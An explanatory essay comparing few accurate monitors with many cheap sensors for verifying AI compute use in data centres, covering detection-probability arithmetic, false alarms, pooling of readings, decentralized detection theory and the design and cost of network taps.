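# Few good monitors or many cheap sensors: how to spend a fixed budget on verifying AI compute

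## What a compute monitor measures and what the budget has to buy

Compute verification means checking, from outside, what the chips in an AI data centre are doing. These are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and they are convenient to regulate because building a leading AI system takes thousands of them running for months. From 2023 to 2025, a US executive order required developers to report models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Researchers have sketched international agreements that would go further by capping training runs or requiring developers to test models before release. Such rules need checking, but most of the instruments for doing so are still paper designs or small experiments.

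Inspectors will have limited money for instruments. In a data centre with ten thousand chips, they could spend a fixed sum on a few accurate, well-protected monitors at the points where most of the information passes, on a rough sensor for every chip, or on some mixture of the two. A sensor on every chip closes the gaps that a few monitors leave, but each sensor may miss more and raise more false alarms than a good monitor, and a single trick may fool all the sensors.

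### The two parties

The field borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover runs the data centre and must show that it keeps the rules. The verifier checks the prover's claims without trusting them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier a government body or a third party. The prover declares which models it trained or ran, on what data, and with what code. A hidden workload is any computation that the prover left out of the declaration or declared falsely.

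The prover that matters most for a monitoring budget is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. A prover that will cheat whatever the odds is more a problem for enforcement than for monitoring. The verifier can deter a covert adversary without catching every violation, as long as the chance of detection is high enough. Baker and colleagues consider a prover of nearly this kind, which picks the way of cheating that is least likely to be discovered. The whole scheme is then about as strong as its weakest part, although they note that this ignores a prover who combines several small violations. Spending more on a part that is already strong therefore adds very little security.

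A second, undeclared data centre could be a weak point in verification, but the choice between few monitors and many sensors applies only to sites the verifier already knows. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden sites as a separate task from accounting for the chips at known ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 candidate mechanisms, also puts covert projects and declared chips in different groups. For secret sites, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to trying to spot the buildings.

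### Where the signals are

In an AI data centre, each server holds several AI chips, often eight, along with ordinary processors and network cards. A rack is a cabinet of servers. Fast links join racks into larger networked units whose chips can work on one job together, and a building holds one or more of these units. The back-end network carries traffic among the chips, while the front-end network connects them to the outside world.

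Each level offers the verifier something different to measure.

| Level | Signal | What it can show | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Telemetry: readings the chip reports about itself, such as power draw, memory use and clock speed | How busy the chip is, and whether the work resembles training or inference (running a finished model for users) | The operator, whose hardware and software deliver the readings |
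| Chip | Power or current, from an external probe; electromagnetic emissions | Whether the pattern of activity matches the declared work | The operator, to admit the probe and leave it alone |
| Rack | Power supplied to the rack | Roughly how many chips are working, and how hard | The operator, to give access to the power distribution units |
| Rack | Data on the links between servers | Whether the exchanged data fit the declared computation | The operator, to admit taps and, if the traffic is encrypted, share keys |
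| Building | Traffic to and from the outside world | What enters and leaves, for comparison with declared work | The operator, to route all traffic past the tap and store the data |
| Building | Total power | The overall scale of activity | The operator or the electricity supplier |
| Building | Cooling | A cross-check on the power readings, since nearly all the power ends up as heat | The operator |
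| Outside the fence | Satellite and infrared images | That a large facility exists, is growing or gives off heat; almost nothing about its workload | Nobody at the site |

Telemetry is the cheapest signal to collect and the easiest to doubt. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that it passes through chips the operator controls, and that the tamper-resistant hardware and firmware needed to make it trustworthy do not exist yet. Readings from a meter on the power feed, or from an antenna, microphone or thermal camera beside the rack, reach the verifier without passing through those chips, but the operator still has to let people in to install the equipment.

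Even a trustworthy power reading can fail to rule out a large amount of undeclared computation. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect power meter and asked how much such computation it could miss. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so a small amount of energy-intensive work can draw the same power as a large amount of low-energy work. From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip, they calculated that hidden work could reach, in the worst case, 1.16 times the machine's maximum output in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. This is an upper bound and may overstate what a real machine can schedule, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41 times that maximum output.

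The bound fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions considered, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work at a known operating point. A more accurate meter would not have helped, since the meter was already perfect. The improvement came from extra information about the work, which the budget has to buy separately.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every link between the chips and the outside world. The taps record a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, so that the verifier can demand the data later and check that nobody has altered them. A hidden workload could still run inside the building, but the taps are meant to stop its results from leaving unnoticed.

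Baker and colleagues sort the monitoring options into six layers. Security features inside the chip could make it sign a record of what it ran. Outside the chip, network taps copy or record the traffic on a data link, and analogue sensors measure quantities such as power and temperature. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Each layer, once fully built, is meant to verify compliance on its own, so that a cheat would have to beat several at once. They base this judgement on published research and 18 expert interviews, and they expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Taps and sensors are easier to retrofit than chip security features. If the security of existing chips proved inadequate, they calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at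 $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Four measures of performance

Sensitivity is the probability that, in a stated period, one monitor flags a hidden workload it covers. A smoke alarm that sounds within a minute in nine out of ten kitchen fires has a sensitivity of 90% over that minute. The false-alarm rate is the probability that, in a stated period, one monitor flags a permitted workload. A car alarm that goes off on three quiet nights in a hundred has a false-alarm rate of 3% a night.

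Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a current probe on the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 23.4 hours of recordings. A statistical model learned what permitted work looks like, in this case inference and idling, and flagged whatever looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of current that contained training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. It also flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the chip was generating text as declared.

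At that 0.6% rate, a busy chip would produce about four false flags an hour, because an hour contains 720 such windows. Kimpson's monitor therefore raises an alarm only when the model flags three of five consecutive windows, which overlap and start a second apart. Under this rule it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These results are very good, but they come from one chip running a small model, and nobody had tuned the disguises against the detector.

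A sensitivity figure is of little use to a buyer without a period and a named violation. The period matters because evidence accumulates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the strongest disguise it found still went undetected by an external power meter after a day in about one run in seven. That is a sensitivity of roughly 86% over a day against that disguise, and it would presumably be lower over an hour.

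Coverage is the share of chips, links or records that at least one monitor observes. It doesn't depend on the quality of the monitors. In a hall of ten thousand chips, an excellent probe that observes one chip has 0.01% coverage.

Detection probability is the probability that the whole system flags a violation of a given size in a given time. Suppose ticket inspectors board one bus in twenty, at random, and check everybody on it. A passenger who rides once without a ticket has a 5% chance of being caught, and one who does it on twenty separate days has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. The probability rises because the violation is bigger, while the inspectors' skill and coverage stay the same. A covert adversary cares only about the system's detection probability, however good or bad the individual monitors are.

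### What a monitor costs

The budget has to cover installation as well as the purchase price. A few standard electricity meters might be enough to read the power of a whole data centre, according to Baker and colleagues, whereas precise readings for each chip may require a redesigned server with a device between every chip and its power supply. Installation can therefore cost more than the instrument, and the cost grows with the number of sensors. Monitoring every data-centre chip in the world would mean making and fitting millions of sensors. One per rack would require far fewer, but the errors would be larger.

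The devices also need protection, for which Baker and colleagues list sealed enclosures that show signs of tampering, routine inspection of a random sample, and cameras. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, because even a working meter can't measure power that bypasses it. The prover will worry that the devices might spy on it, so it will want to vet the design, watch the manufacture and take some units apart. Much of this work is paid for once per design, which favours large numbers of one simple sensor over several complicated instruments.

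Data handling needs vary greatly with the signal. Traffic between servers, at around 100 gigabytes a second per tap, would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap there has to sample the data or process them on the spot. Storing what users send to a model is much easier, and Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that it adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it. In the design of Cankaya and colleagues, the prover pays for storage and must keep the data behind each fingerprint for as long as the agreement requires. Analysis may also need a trusted cluster, a separate set of computers that both sides secure so that the verifier can run its tests without taking the prover's secrets.

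Finally, the budget has to cover investigating alarms. Baker and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses to an unclear finding, starting with a request for clarification, then focused investigations and more intrusive measures, and ending with a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty. The milder responses take staff time. A pause idles very expensive hardware, and if the alarm was false, the prover has lost that computing time unnecessarily. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access, such as inspections, can often substitute for technical monitors that are not ready, so some of the budget could go to people from the start.

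The price per device is therefore a poor guide for comparing plans. Cankaya and colleagues expect developing a demonstration unit of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding comparatively little. Engineering accounts for nearly all the cost of the first unit, but by the thousandth, most of the cost is parts, fitting and upkeep. A quoted price may refer to either. It also does not show how many chips the device covers, which differs greatly between a tap on a building's outside link and a clamp on one chip's cable. Two plans can be compared only by the full yearly cost of reaching the same probability of detecting the same violation.

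False alarms can outweigh everything else in that sum. If the rate in Kimpson's experiment, one alarm in 8.8 hours, held for each of ten thousand chips, the verifier would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. If each took a person ten minutes to clear (an assumption, and perhaps a generous one), the work would occupy well over five hundred people full time. A rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain, and software could presumably dismiss many alarms before anyone looked at them. But even a rate one hundred times lower would leave one site with about 270 false alarms a day, which would take 45 hours to clear.

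## How number and quality combine into a probability of detection

Suppose each monitor costs c, including installation, protection and upkeep, so a verifier with budget B can buy n = B/c monitors. The site has N racks, and the prover runs a hidden workload on m of them. Each monitor covers one rack and flags a hidden workload there with sensitivity p. The verifier places the monitors at random so that the prover cannot tell which racks to avoid.

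Any one of the m racks has a monitor with probability n/N, and that monitor flags the workload with probability p. The system therefore catches this rack with probability (n/N) · p and misses it with probability 1 − (n/N) · p. The prover escapes only if the system misses all m racks. Treating the misses as independent and multiplying them gives

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − (n/N) · p)^m

The formula is approximate because the verifier can't put the same monitor on two racks, so the misses are not quite independent. In the example below, the error is less than 0.002.

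This section uses a single example with invented numbers. A hall has 1,000 racks, the prover runs a hidden workload on 10 of them, and the verifier has $1 million. The verifier could buy 100 good monitors at $10,000 each, with a sensitivity of 0.95 over a day. They would cover a tenth of the racks, so the detection probability over a day would be 1 − 0.905^10, or about 0.63. Alternatively, the verifier could buy 1,000 cheap sensors at $1,000 each, with a sensitivity of 0.30 over a day. They would cover every rack, so the detection probability would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 0.97.

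The cheap sensors make the better system, even though they miss the workload on any given rack seven times out of ten, because the good monitors leave 900 racks unwatched. Making the good monitors perfect would raise their probability of detection only from 0.63 to 0.65. To reach 0.90, the verifier would need 217 good monitors, costing about $2.2 million.

### Sensitivity per dollar

Since n = B/c, the product (n/N) · p equals (B/N) · (p/c). The budget and the number of racks are fixed, so the choice of monitor affects the result only through p/c, its sensitivity per dollar. The good monitor has a sensitivity of 0.095 per $1,000, and the cheap sensor has 0.30. Halving both sensitivity and price leaves the result unchanged, so two hundred monitors at $5,000 each, with a sensitivity of 0.475, again give 0.63.

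This works only while some racks have no monitor, and a thousand cheap sensors cover every rack. A $500 sensor with a sensitivity of 0.15 may therefore not be the even trade it appears to be. A thousand of them would cover the hall for $500,000 and detect the workload with probability 0.80. The other $500,000 could buy only second sensors for the same racks, which help to the extent that they don't repeat the errors of the first. Real sites have the same limit. One option that Baker and colleagues describe is an electricity meter on the power distribution unit connected to each server, and a hall has a limited number of those units.

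*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies the same reasoning to random inspections of AI chips. Each chip would record a fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) at random times, once every ten days on average. A chip that spent thirty days on a forbidden training run would hold at least one incriminating fingerprint with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 0.95. An inspector who picks a chip at random would therefore find evidence with a probability of 0.95 times the share of chips that took part in the run.

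Suppose ten of a prover's 1,000 chips spend a year on a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The verifier then needs 243 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching it. If the prover owns 100,000 chips and still uses ten, the verifier needs 24,300. Larger runs are much easier to find because they occupy more chips. Catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would take only 60 inspections a year among the same 100,000 chips.

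The prover might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, this lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%, because a longer run faces more inspections. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the probability. Both results depend on drawing a new random sample in each period. Monitors permanently fixed to 100 of 1,000 racks don't give this protection, because a prover using one of the other 900 can stay there for years.

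### Holding false alarms down

The comparison so far has favored the cheap sensors because it hasn't counted their false alarms against them. Suppose each sensor has a false-alarm rate of 1% a day. A thousand of them then raise ten false alarms a day, whether or not anybody is cheating. On a day with a hidden workload, they would raise about thirteen alarms, of which three would be true.

A fair comparison allows both systems the same number of false alarms, say 0.1 a day for the whole hall. Each of the hundred good monitors can then have a false alarm rate of 0.1% a day, and the example assumes that their sensitivity is still 0.95 at that rate. Each of the thousand cheap sensors has to get down to 0.01% a day, a hundredth of its present rate. The sensors can do this by flagging only higher readings, but they then miss more hidden workloads.

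How many more depends on the distribution of the readings. Suppose they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, with the same spread whether or not a hidden workload is present. The separation, d′, is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It follows from the two rates already given:

- A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the alarm threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average permitted reading.
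- A sensitivity of 0.30 puts the same threshold 0.52 standard deviations above the average reading with a hidden workload.
- The difference is the separation, d′ ≈ 1.8.

A false-alarm rate of 0.01% raises the threshold to 3.72 standard deviations, which is 1.92 above the average reading from a rack with a hidden workload. Only about 3% of readings from such a rack get that high. With a sensitivity of roughly 0.03 on each of the ten racks, the system's detection probability drops from 0.97 to 0.24, while that of the good monitors stays at 0.63.

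The ranking has reversed, although the sensors, prices and workload are the same. Sensitivity per dollar still ranks the options correctly, provided the verifier measures the sensitivities at false-alarm rates it can tolerate. At those rates, the good monitor provides more than three times as much sensitivity per dollar as the cheap sensor. The figure of 0.24 is less reliable than the direction of the change, because it depends on the far tail of the Gaussian curve. Real power readings may well produce extreme values more often than a Gaussian distribution would, and the threshold would then have to be even higher.

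### Adding readings together

Each sensor in this system raises the alarm on its own, which wastes information. A reading just below a sensor's threshold is ignored, even if the sensors on nine neighbouring racks also read just below theirs. The alternative is to add up the readings and test the total.

Adding k readings from racks that all carry the hidden workload makes the gap between the averages k times as large. If the noise in the readings is independent, some of it cancels, and the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √k. The total therefore has a d′ k/√k = √k times that of one reading. For ten racks, d′ rises from 1.8 to 1.8 × √10, or 5.7. At the same threshold of one false alarm in 10,000, a combined test on the ten racks has about a 0.98 probability of detecting the workload.

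With pooling, the verifier should instead compare monitors by separation squared per dollar, because a sum b buys k = b/c sensors and the square of their pooled separation is k · d′², or b · (d′²/c). A sensor with half the separation is now worth buying only if it costs at most a quarter as much.

In the example, a sensitivity of 0.95 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to a d′ of 4.7. For $10,000, the verifier can buy one such monitor or ten cheap sensors with a pooled d′ of 5.7. The cheap sensors are the better purchase as long as they cost less than about $1,450 each. This result depends on whether the verifier can pool their readings.

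The same rule appears in work on measuring temperature and flow. *Multifidelity sensor placement in Bayesian state estimation problems* (Ramon, Sarnoski and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between cheap, noisy sensors and expensive, precise ones. It repeatedly buys whichever sensor adds the most information per unit of cost. The paper derives an approximate break-even point at which price is inversely proportional to noise variance, so a sensor with one tenth of the variance is worth ten times the price. Since d′ is the signal divided by the noise, this is the same as equal d′² per dollar.

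Their test results match the rule. With a budget of 100 and cheap sensors that had twice the noise at a sixth of the price, the procedure selected only cheap ones. When the cheap sensors had five times the noise at a fifth of the price, it selected only expensive ones, twenty in all. Very close to break-even, it selected 19 cheap sensors and 21 expensive ones.

Near that point, the mix of cheap and expensive sensors may hardly matter. Ramon and colleagues also tried a second procedure, which considers whole combinations of sensors instead of buying them one at a time. To reconstruct sea-surface temperatures, the first procedure chose 20 cheap sensors and 5 expensive ones, while the second chose 1 cheap sensor and 10 expensive ones. The average errors were 10.4% and 9.8%, respectively. For fluid flow past a cylinder, the two mixes also differed greatly, but the errors were the same to four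 decimal places.

However, choosing sensors by information per dollar can give very poor results when there are few places to put them. If there is only one place, this rule may fill it with a cheap sensor and leave most of the budget unspent. Ramon and colleagues prove that the result can be arbitrarily far from the best one. A site with few good measuring points is in a similar position, so the verifier should buy the best monitor it can afford there.

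*Multi-fidelity sensor selection* (Clark, Brunton and Kutz, 2020) compares spending a fixed budget on many cheap sensors, a few expensive ones or a mix. In simulations, many cheap sensors usually won when both types had little noise, and a few expensive ones tended to win when the cheap type was much noisier. When both types were about equally noisy, many sensors did better if the data contained many independent patterns. The task was to reconstruct a complete picture from a few readings, not to raise an alarm, so the paper's guidelines apply only loosely here. By analogy, though, they favour wide coverage when a workload could be on any racks.

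### Which racks belong together

The 0.98 assumes that the verifier knows which ten racks to add up. It may be able to narrow them down, because training spread over several racks needs fast links between them. A verifier with a plan of the cabling could divide the hall into a hundred fixed groups of ten well-connected racks. With a hundred totals to test, it can allow each a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and still average 0.1 false alarms a day across the whole hall. But the prover decides where the workload runs and may also know the groups.

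The table gives the detection probability over one day for the thousand cheap sensors, always at 0.1 false alarms a day.

| How the verifier uses the readings | Where the ten hidden racks are | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor raises the alarm alone | Anywhere | 0.24 |
| Totals for 100 fixed groups of ten | All in one group | 0.995 |
| Totals for 100 fixed groups of ten | Five in each of two groups | 0.65 |
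| Totals for 100 fixed groups of ten | One in each of ten groups | 0.06 |
| One total for the whole hall | Anywhere | 0.24 |

When each group contains a single hidden rack, the nine honest racks add noise but no signal, and d′ falls from 1.8 to 0.57. The verifier would have done better not to pool. Spreading out in this way slows the prover's work, because its racks have to exchange data over slower links. The slowdown could be large for training, but may be close to zero for work that the prover can split into independent pieces, such as running a finished model.

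The single total for the whole hall has the same weakness, with 990 honest racks diluting the signal from the ten. Its 0.24 is also less useful than the 0.24 in the first row. With one test a day, an allowance of 0.1 false alarms a day means that the alarm sounds on a tenth of honest days, and an alarm does not show the verifier which racks to inspect.

Searching for the group instead would give up much of what pooling gained, because the verifier would need a threshold high enough to allow for chance. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten racks out of a thousand, and some of these combinations will look suspicious by chance. Even when no racks are hidden, the ten highest of a thousand readings lie on average about 2.6 standard deviations above normal, while the ten hidden racks average only 1.8. The ten most suspicious-looking racks will therefore usually include many that are not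 part of the hidden group.

Rachlin, Negi and Khosla (2009), in *The Sensing Capacity of Sensor Networks*, studied detection problems of this kind, where the number of possible situations grows exponentially, since k positions that may each contain a target have 2^k possible arrangements. They defined a network's sensing capacity as the largest number of positions per sensor reading at which the probability of error can still approach zero as the network grows. This sets a minimum number of sensors. They also found that sensors covering fewer positions each could sometimes reach a given accuracy with fewer readings than sensors covering more. Their sensors had to identify the occupied positions, to within a tolerated share of errors. The verifier's task is easier at first, because it only needs to know whether any rack is being used to cheat, but it will want the location before sending somebody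 to look.

Pooling readings over time avoids the grouping problem, because the verifier doesn't need to know which other racks are involved. If the hidden workload stays on the same racks for ten days, and the noise is independent from one day to the next, ten daily readings from a single cheap sensor also give a d′ of 5.7. The prover can respond by moving the workload around, but this has its own drawbacks.

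Successive observations may be far from independent, though. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated disguised training runs, and the strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. If each of the 288 observations in a day gave an independent 27% chance of detection, practically no disguised run would last a day unnoticed, but up to 13% did. Part of the difference may come from the strict limit on false alarms for the full day, 0.1% per run. The rest presumably comes from dependence between observations, since a run that is well hidden in one is probably well hidden in the next.

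### When communication is the limit

A well-known mathematical argument for using many simple sensors assumes a limit on communication rather than spending. In *Decentralized detection in sensor networks*, Chamberland and Veeravalli (2003) considered wireless sensors that all observe the same event and report to a central computer, which decides whether the event is happening. The sensors share a channel that can carry only R bits in total, so a few sensors could each send a detailed reading, or R sensors could each send a one-bit yes or no.

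Their condition for preferring single bits uses a quantity called Chernoff information, which measures how well a reading distinguishes two hypotheses. Here these would be "no hidden workload" and "hidden workload". If f₀(x) and f₁(x) are the probability densities of a reading x under the two hypotheses, the Chernoff information is

C = −min log ∫ f₀(x)^α · f₁(x)^(1−α) dx

where the minimum is over all values of α between 0 and 1. If the two distributions are identical, the integral is 1 and C is zero. The less they overlap, the larger C becomes. Its practical meaning is a speed: with k independent readings, the probability of a wrong verdict shrinks roughly as e^(−kC). For two Gaussian curves with equal spread, C = d′²/8.

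Chamberland and Veeravalli proved that R identical one-bit sensors are the best possible design under these conditions:

- Once the true state of affairs is given, the readings are independent and have the same distribution.
- The designer can use as many sensors as the channel has bits.
- Some one-bit summary keeps at least half the Chernoff information of the full reading.

The proof starts by replacing any sensor that sends r bits, where r is at least two, with r one-bit sensors, which keeps the total number of bits the same. Each new sensor supplies at least half the information in a full reading, so two or more together supply at least as much as a full reading, which is the most the old sensor could have supplied. Repeating this replacement leaves only one-bit sensors and never reduces the total information.

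The cheap sensor in the example meets the last condition. With a d′ of 1.8, its full reading has a Chernoff information of about 0.41. If it reports only whether the reading lies above or below the midpoint between the two averages, the report is wrong about 18% of the time under either hypothesis, and its Chernoff information is 0.26, or 63% of the original. Two such sensors together supply 0.51, which exceeds what one sensor could supply with unlimited bits. Chamberland and Veeravalli showed that the condition also holds for certain other Gaussian and exponential models.

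A data centre meets the other conditions less well. In a later review, *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007) consider it reasonable to assume independence when the noise comes from the sensors' own limited accuracy, but warn that the assumption may fail when the observed process is itself random or when outside noise affects the sensors. Much of the variation in a rack's power comes from its workload, and racks on the same job rise and fall together, so correlated errors are likely. Chamberland and Veeravalli also study correlated readings, for sensors placed along a line, in *How Dense Should a Sensor Network Be for Detection With Correlated Observations?* (2006). The readings will also not all have the same distribution unless the observed racks are all affected or all unaffected. In the example, 990 of the thousand sensors observe unaffected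 racks.

The number of sensors is also limited. If there are fewer places for sensors than bits the channel can carry, one-bit sensors leave part of the channel unused, and the theorem no longer applies. Tarighati and Jaldén (2015), in *Rate Allocation for Decentralized Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, showed that a designer with a fixed number of sensors should give each the same number of bits if each extra bit from a sensor adds no more Chernoff information than the bit before it. They checked numerically that this condition holds for Gaussian readings. In a test with six sensors sharing 12 bits, two bits each gave a lower probability of error than any of the unequal divisions they tried.

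In a companion paper, *Optimality of Rate Balancing in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015), Tarighati and Jaldén used a related measure that is easier to handle mathematically. They proved that, for signals in Laplacian noise, a common kind, the designer loses nothing by requiring that the numbers of bits the sensors send differ by at most one. They conjecture the same for Gaussian noise and give supporting evidence, but no proof. So when the number of sensors is fixed, there is still reason to treat them alike, but not to limit each to one bit. Both papers assume that the sensors make equally good observations, so neither shows whether to buy better ones.

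The larger difficulty in applying this to compute verification is that bits are rarely scarce. If a thousand racks each sent a 16-bit power reading every second, the total would be two kilobytes a second, which almost any cable can carry. Reducing those readings to yes or no would throw away information and save almost no bandwidth. Taps on the network links are the exception. They copy far too much traffic to send elsewhere in full, so a short summary from each tap could make sense for the reason the theorem gives.

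Chamberland and Veeravalli's review gives a more general result that is closer to the verifier's problem. The budget can be a number of bits, electrical power, the cost of the whole system or some combination. If the readings are independent and identically distributed, identical sensors become optimal as the budget grows without limit. The best type is then the one with the most Chernoff information per unit of the resource. For Gaussian readings and a budget in dollars, this ratio is d′²/(8c), which ranks sensors in the same order as d′²/c.

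Their second version suits a verifier better because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the prover is to cheat. It treats the event as rare and replaces Chernoff information with relative entropy, another measure of the difference between two distributions. For Gaussian readings, relative entropy equals d′²/2, so the ranking is again the same. The result is exact only for very large numbers of sensors, and it still assumes that every sensor can observe the event.

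The budget must also cover getting the readings to the verifier. In *Decentralized detection in resource-limited sensor network architectures* (2008), Tay compared large networks in which some sensors die with networks in which some messages arrive wrong. His results suggest that reliable communication matters more than sensors that never fail. The other sensors can partly make up for a dead one, but a corrupted message counts as evidence for the wrong conclusion. Tay assumes that errors occur at random, whereas a prover with access to the cables could choose which messages to corrupt.

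## The case for a few accurate monitors on the network links

In the thousand-rack example, the hundred good monitors did worse than the cheap sensors because each monitor watched only one rack, leaving 900 unwatched. Placing monitors where the traffic of many racks comes together avoids this problem. A hidden workload needs instructions and data from outside, and it is of little use to the prover until its results get out. If a few cables are the chips' only connection to the outside, all of that traffic has to cross them. A recorder on each cable covers every chip behind it, so a few devices give full coverage, and the verifier can afford to make each one accurate and hard to tamper with.

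Naci Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) that a verifier who could record and check everything crossing a site's boundary would, in principle, need no other taps. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and is also the first author of the fingerprinting design that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026. Cankaya and colleagues rely on the results of almost any useful hidden computation being too large to leave the site through the small leaks that remain.

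The case for accurate monitors also rests on how much a tap records. In a later working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects governments to want rules such as "run only approved models" or "never use them for fraud". If such a rule requires evidence on each workload, a verifier can learn a good deal about compliance from the questions and answers that cross the outside links, but little from the total operations performed or electricity used.

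### From copied traffic to a later check

The designs differ in their details, but a tap turns traffic into evidence in roughly these steps:

1. The tap copies everything on the cable. A user's question goes in and the model's answer comes out, mixed with file transfers, staff logins and other users' traffic. The tap doesn't try to tell them apart.
2. It separates the contents from the packaging. Network equipment wraps each piece of data in headers (addresses, sequence numbers and so on) that operators rarely keep. The prover could not reproduce a hash that included lost headers, so the tap either hashes the contents alone or somebody has to store the headers too, which by Cankaya's estimate roughly triples the storage.
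3. It hashes the contents in batches. A hash is a short number, here 256 bits long, that a fixed procedure computes from the data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to recover long, unpredictable data from a hash or to find other data with the same one.
4. It attaches a time. In the later working paper, Cankaya moves this job to the two parties, who each note when a hash arrives, because a very precise timestamp contains digits that nobody can check.
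5. It sends the hash to the verifier. This is the commitment. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of the same signal, and the prover computes the hashes again from its own data to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
6. The prover keeps the contents, along with a list of which job each hash belongs to.

At any later date the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random and demand the contents they were computed from. The prover delivers these to the trusted cluster, which in this design is small, sealed off and inside the prover's own building. The cluster hashes the contents again. The prover fails the check outright if it can't produce the contents or if the hashes differ. If the hashes match, the cluster reruns the declared job on the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. A difference between them calls for an investigation, since it could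 come from a false declaration or a technical fault.

Passing many such checks is also indirect evidence against hidden work. Cankaya and colleagues reason that a prover whose declared jobs are all real would have had no time or free chips for anything else. That holds only if the declared jobs used as much computing as the prover claims, and Baker and colleagues warn that a prover may have ways to inflate the figure. A tap records what went in and came out, so the verifier must partly infer how much computing happened in between.

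The two sides must agree on how much data each hash covers. Hashing every packet separately would force the verifier to store an enormous number of hashes, while hashing once a month would mean recomputing a month of work for a single challenge. Very small batches also endanger the prover's secrets. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, drawn from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip, trying 2 × 10^14 hashes a second for a month, could test every plausible sequence of nearly seven tokens, assuming about a thousand likely choices at each step. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, or a larger batch such as a hundred packets per hash.

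### Fibre, copper and the three kinds of link

A tap on optical fibre can be as simple as a passive splitter, which is two strands of glass fused together so that some of the light, typically 5% or 10%, passes into the second strand. The splitter contains no electronics, adds no meaningful delay and can't alter the traffic. An inspector can check it with a microscope.

Diverting light to a monitor weakens the signal on the live link, and fast optical links tolerate only a few decibels of loss between the two ends. Diverting 10% of the light causes a loss of about 0.5 decibels, and diverting 5% causes a loss of about 0.2, not counting small losses in the splitter and its joints. Cankaya calculates that single-mode fibre, the narrow-core type used for longer distances, can tolerate either split. The wider multimode fibre that often connects machines within a unit can tolerate only the 5% split,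 and only if the cable runs directly from end to end. Even that may be optimistic for a large site, because measurements from Meta's data centres show that received power varies widely from link to link. A loss that the average link can tolerate would cause some of the weakest ones to fail, and a brief fault on one link can disrupt a training job that uses thousands of chips.

An active tap interrupts the cable, receives the signal, holds it briefly and sends it on. This lets the tap smooth out the timing and overwrite header fields that could otherwise take arbitrary values, which leaves less room for concealed messages. The delay hardly matters on links to the outside world, because a model needs 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, but it would be a serious handicap between chips that exchange data constantly. An active tap can also fail and cut off everything behind it, so it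 has to be at least as reliable as the network.

Copper cables, which connect chips within a rack over a few metres, can't be split passively. Somebody has to either decode the electrical signal and send it on, or persuade the maker of the rack's switch chips to add an output for a copy. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and complex, and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin.

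A data centre has three kinds of link worth tapping. Links to the outside world carry prompts, answers and instructions. Storage links carry training data and model weights, so a tap there shows which models the chips load and when they save a copy of a model during training. Links between chips carry the intermediate numbers of a calculation, which mean nothing by themselves but identify the computation almost uniquely.

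### What the taps would cost

No one has built any of this at scale, and every price here is a paper estimate. Cankaya begins with a unit of 32 servers holding 256 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published how fast its own servers process text. At that speed, with six servers reading prompts and 26 writing answers at 14,800 tokens a second each, the unit produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Chat services often send each token in its own message, which takes up about 250 bytes even when the token is one short word. The outgoing traffic is then

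385,000 × 250 bytes × 8 bits ≈ 0.77 Gb/s

An ordinary 10 Gb/s network card could handle that with plenty to spare. A site of 200,000 chips contains about 780 such units and would send about 600 Gb/s. Cankaya then multiplies by 100, in case the real traffic is much heavier, to get 60 Tb/s. One mid-range programmable chip can hash 400 Gb/s, and each needs two transceivers, the parts that convert between light and electrical signals:

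- 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each come to $750,000.
- 300 transceivers at $450 each come to $135,000.

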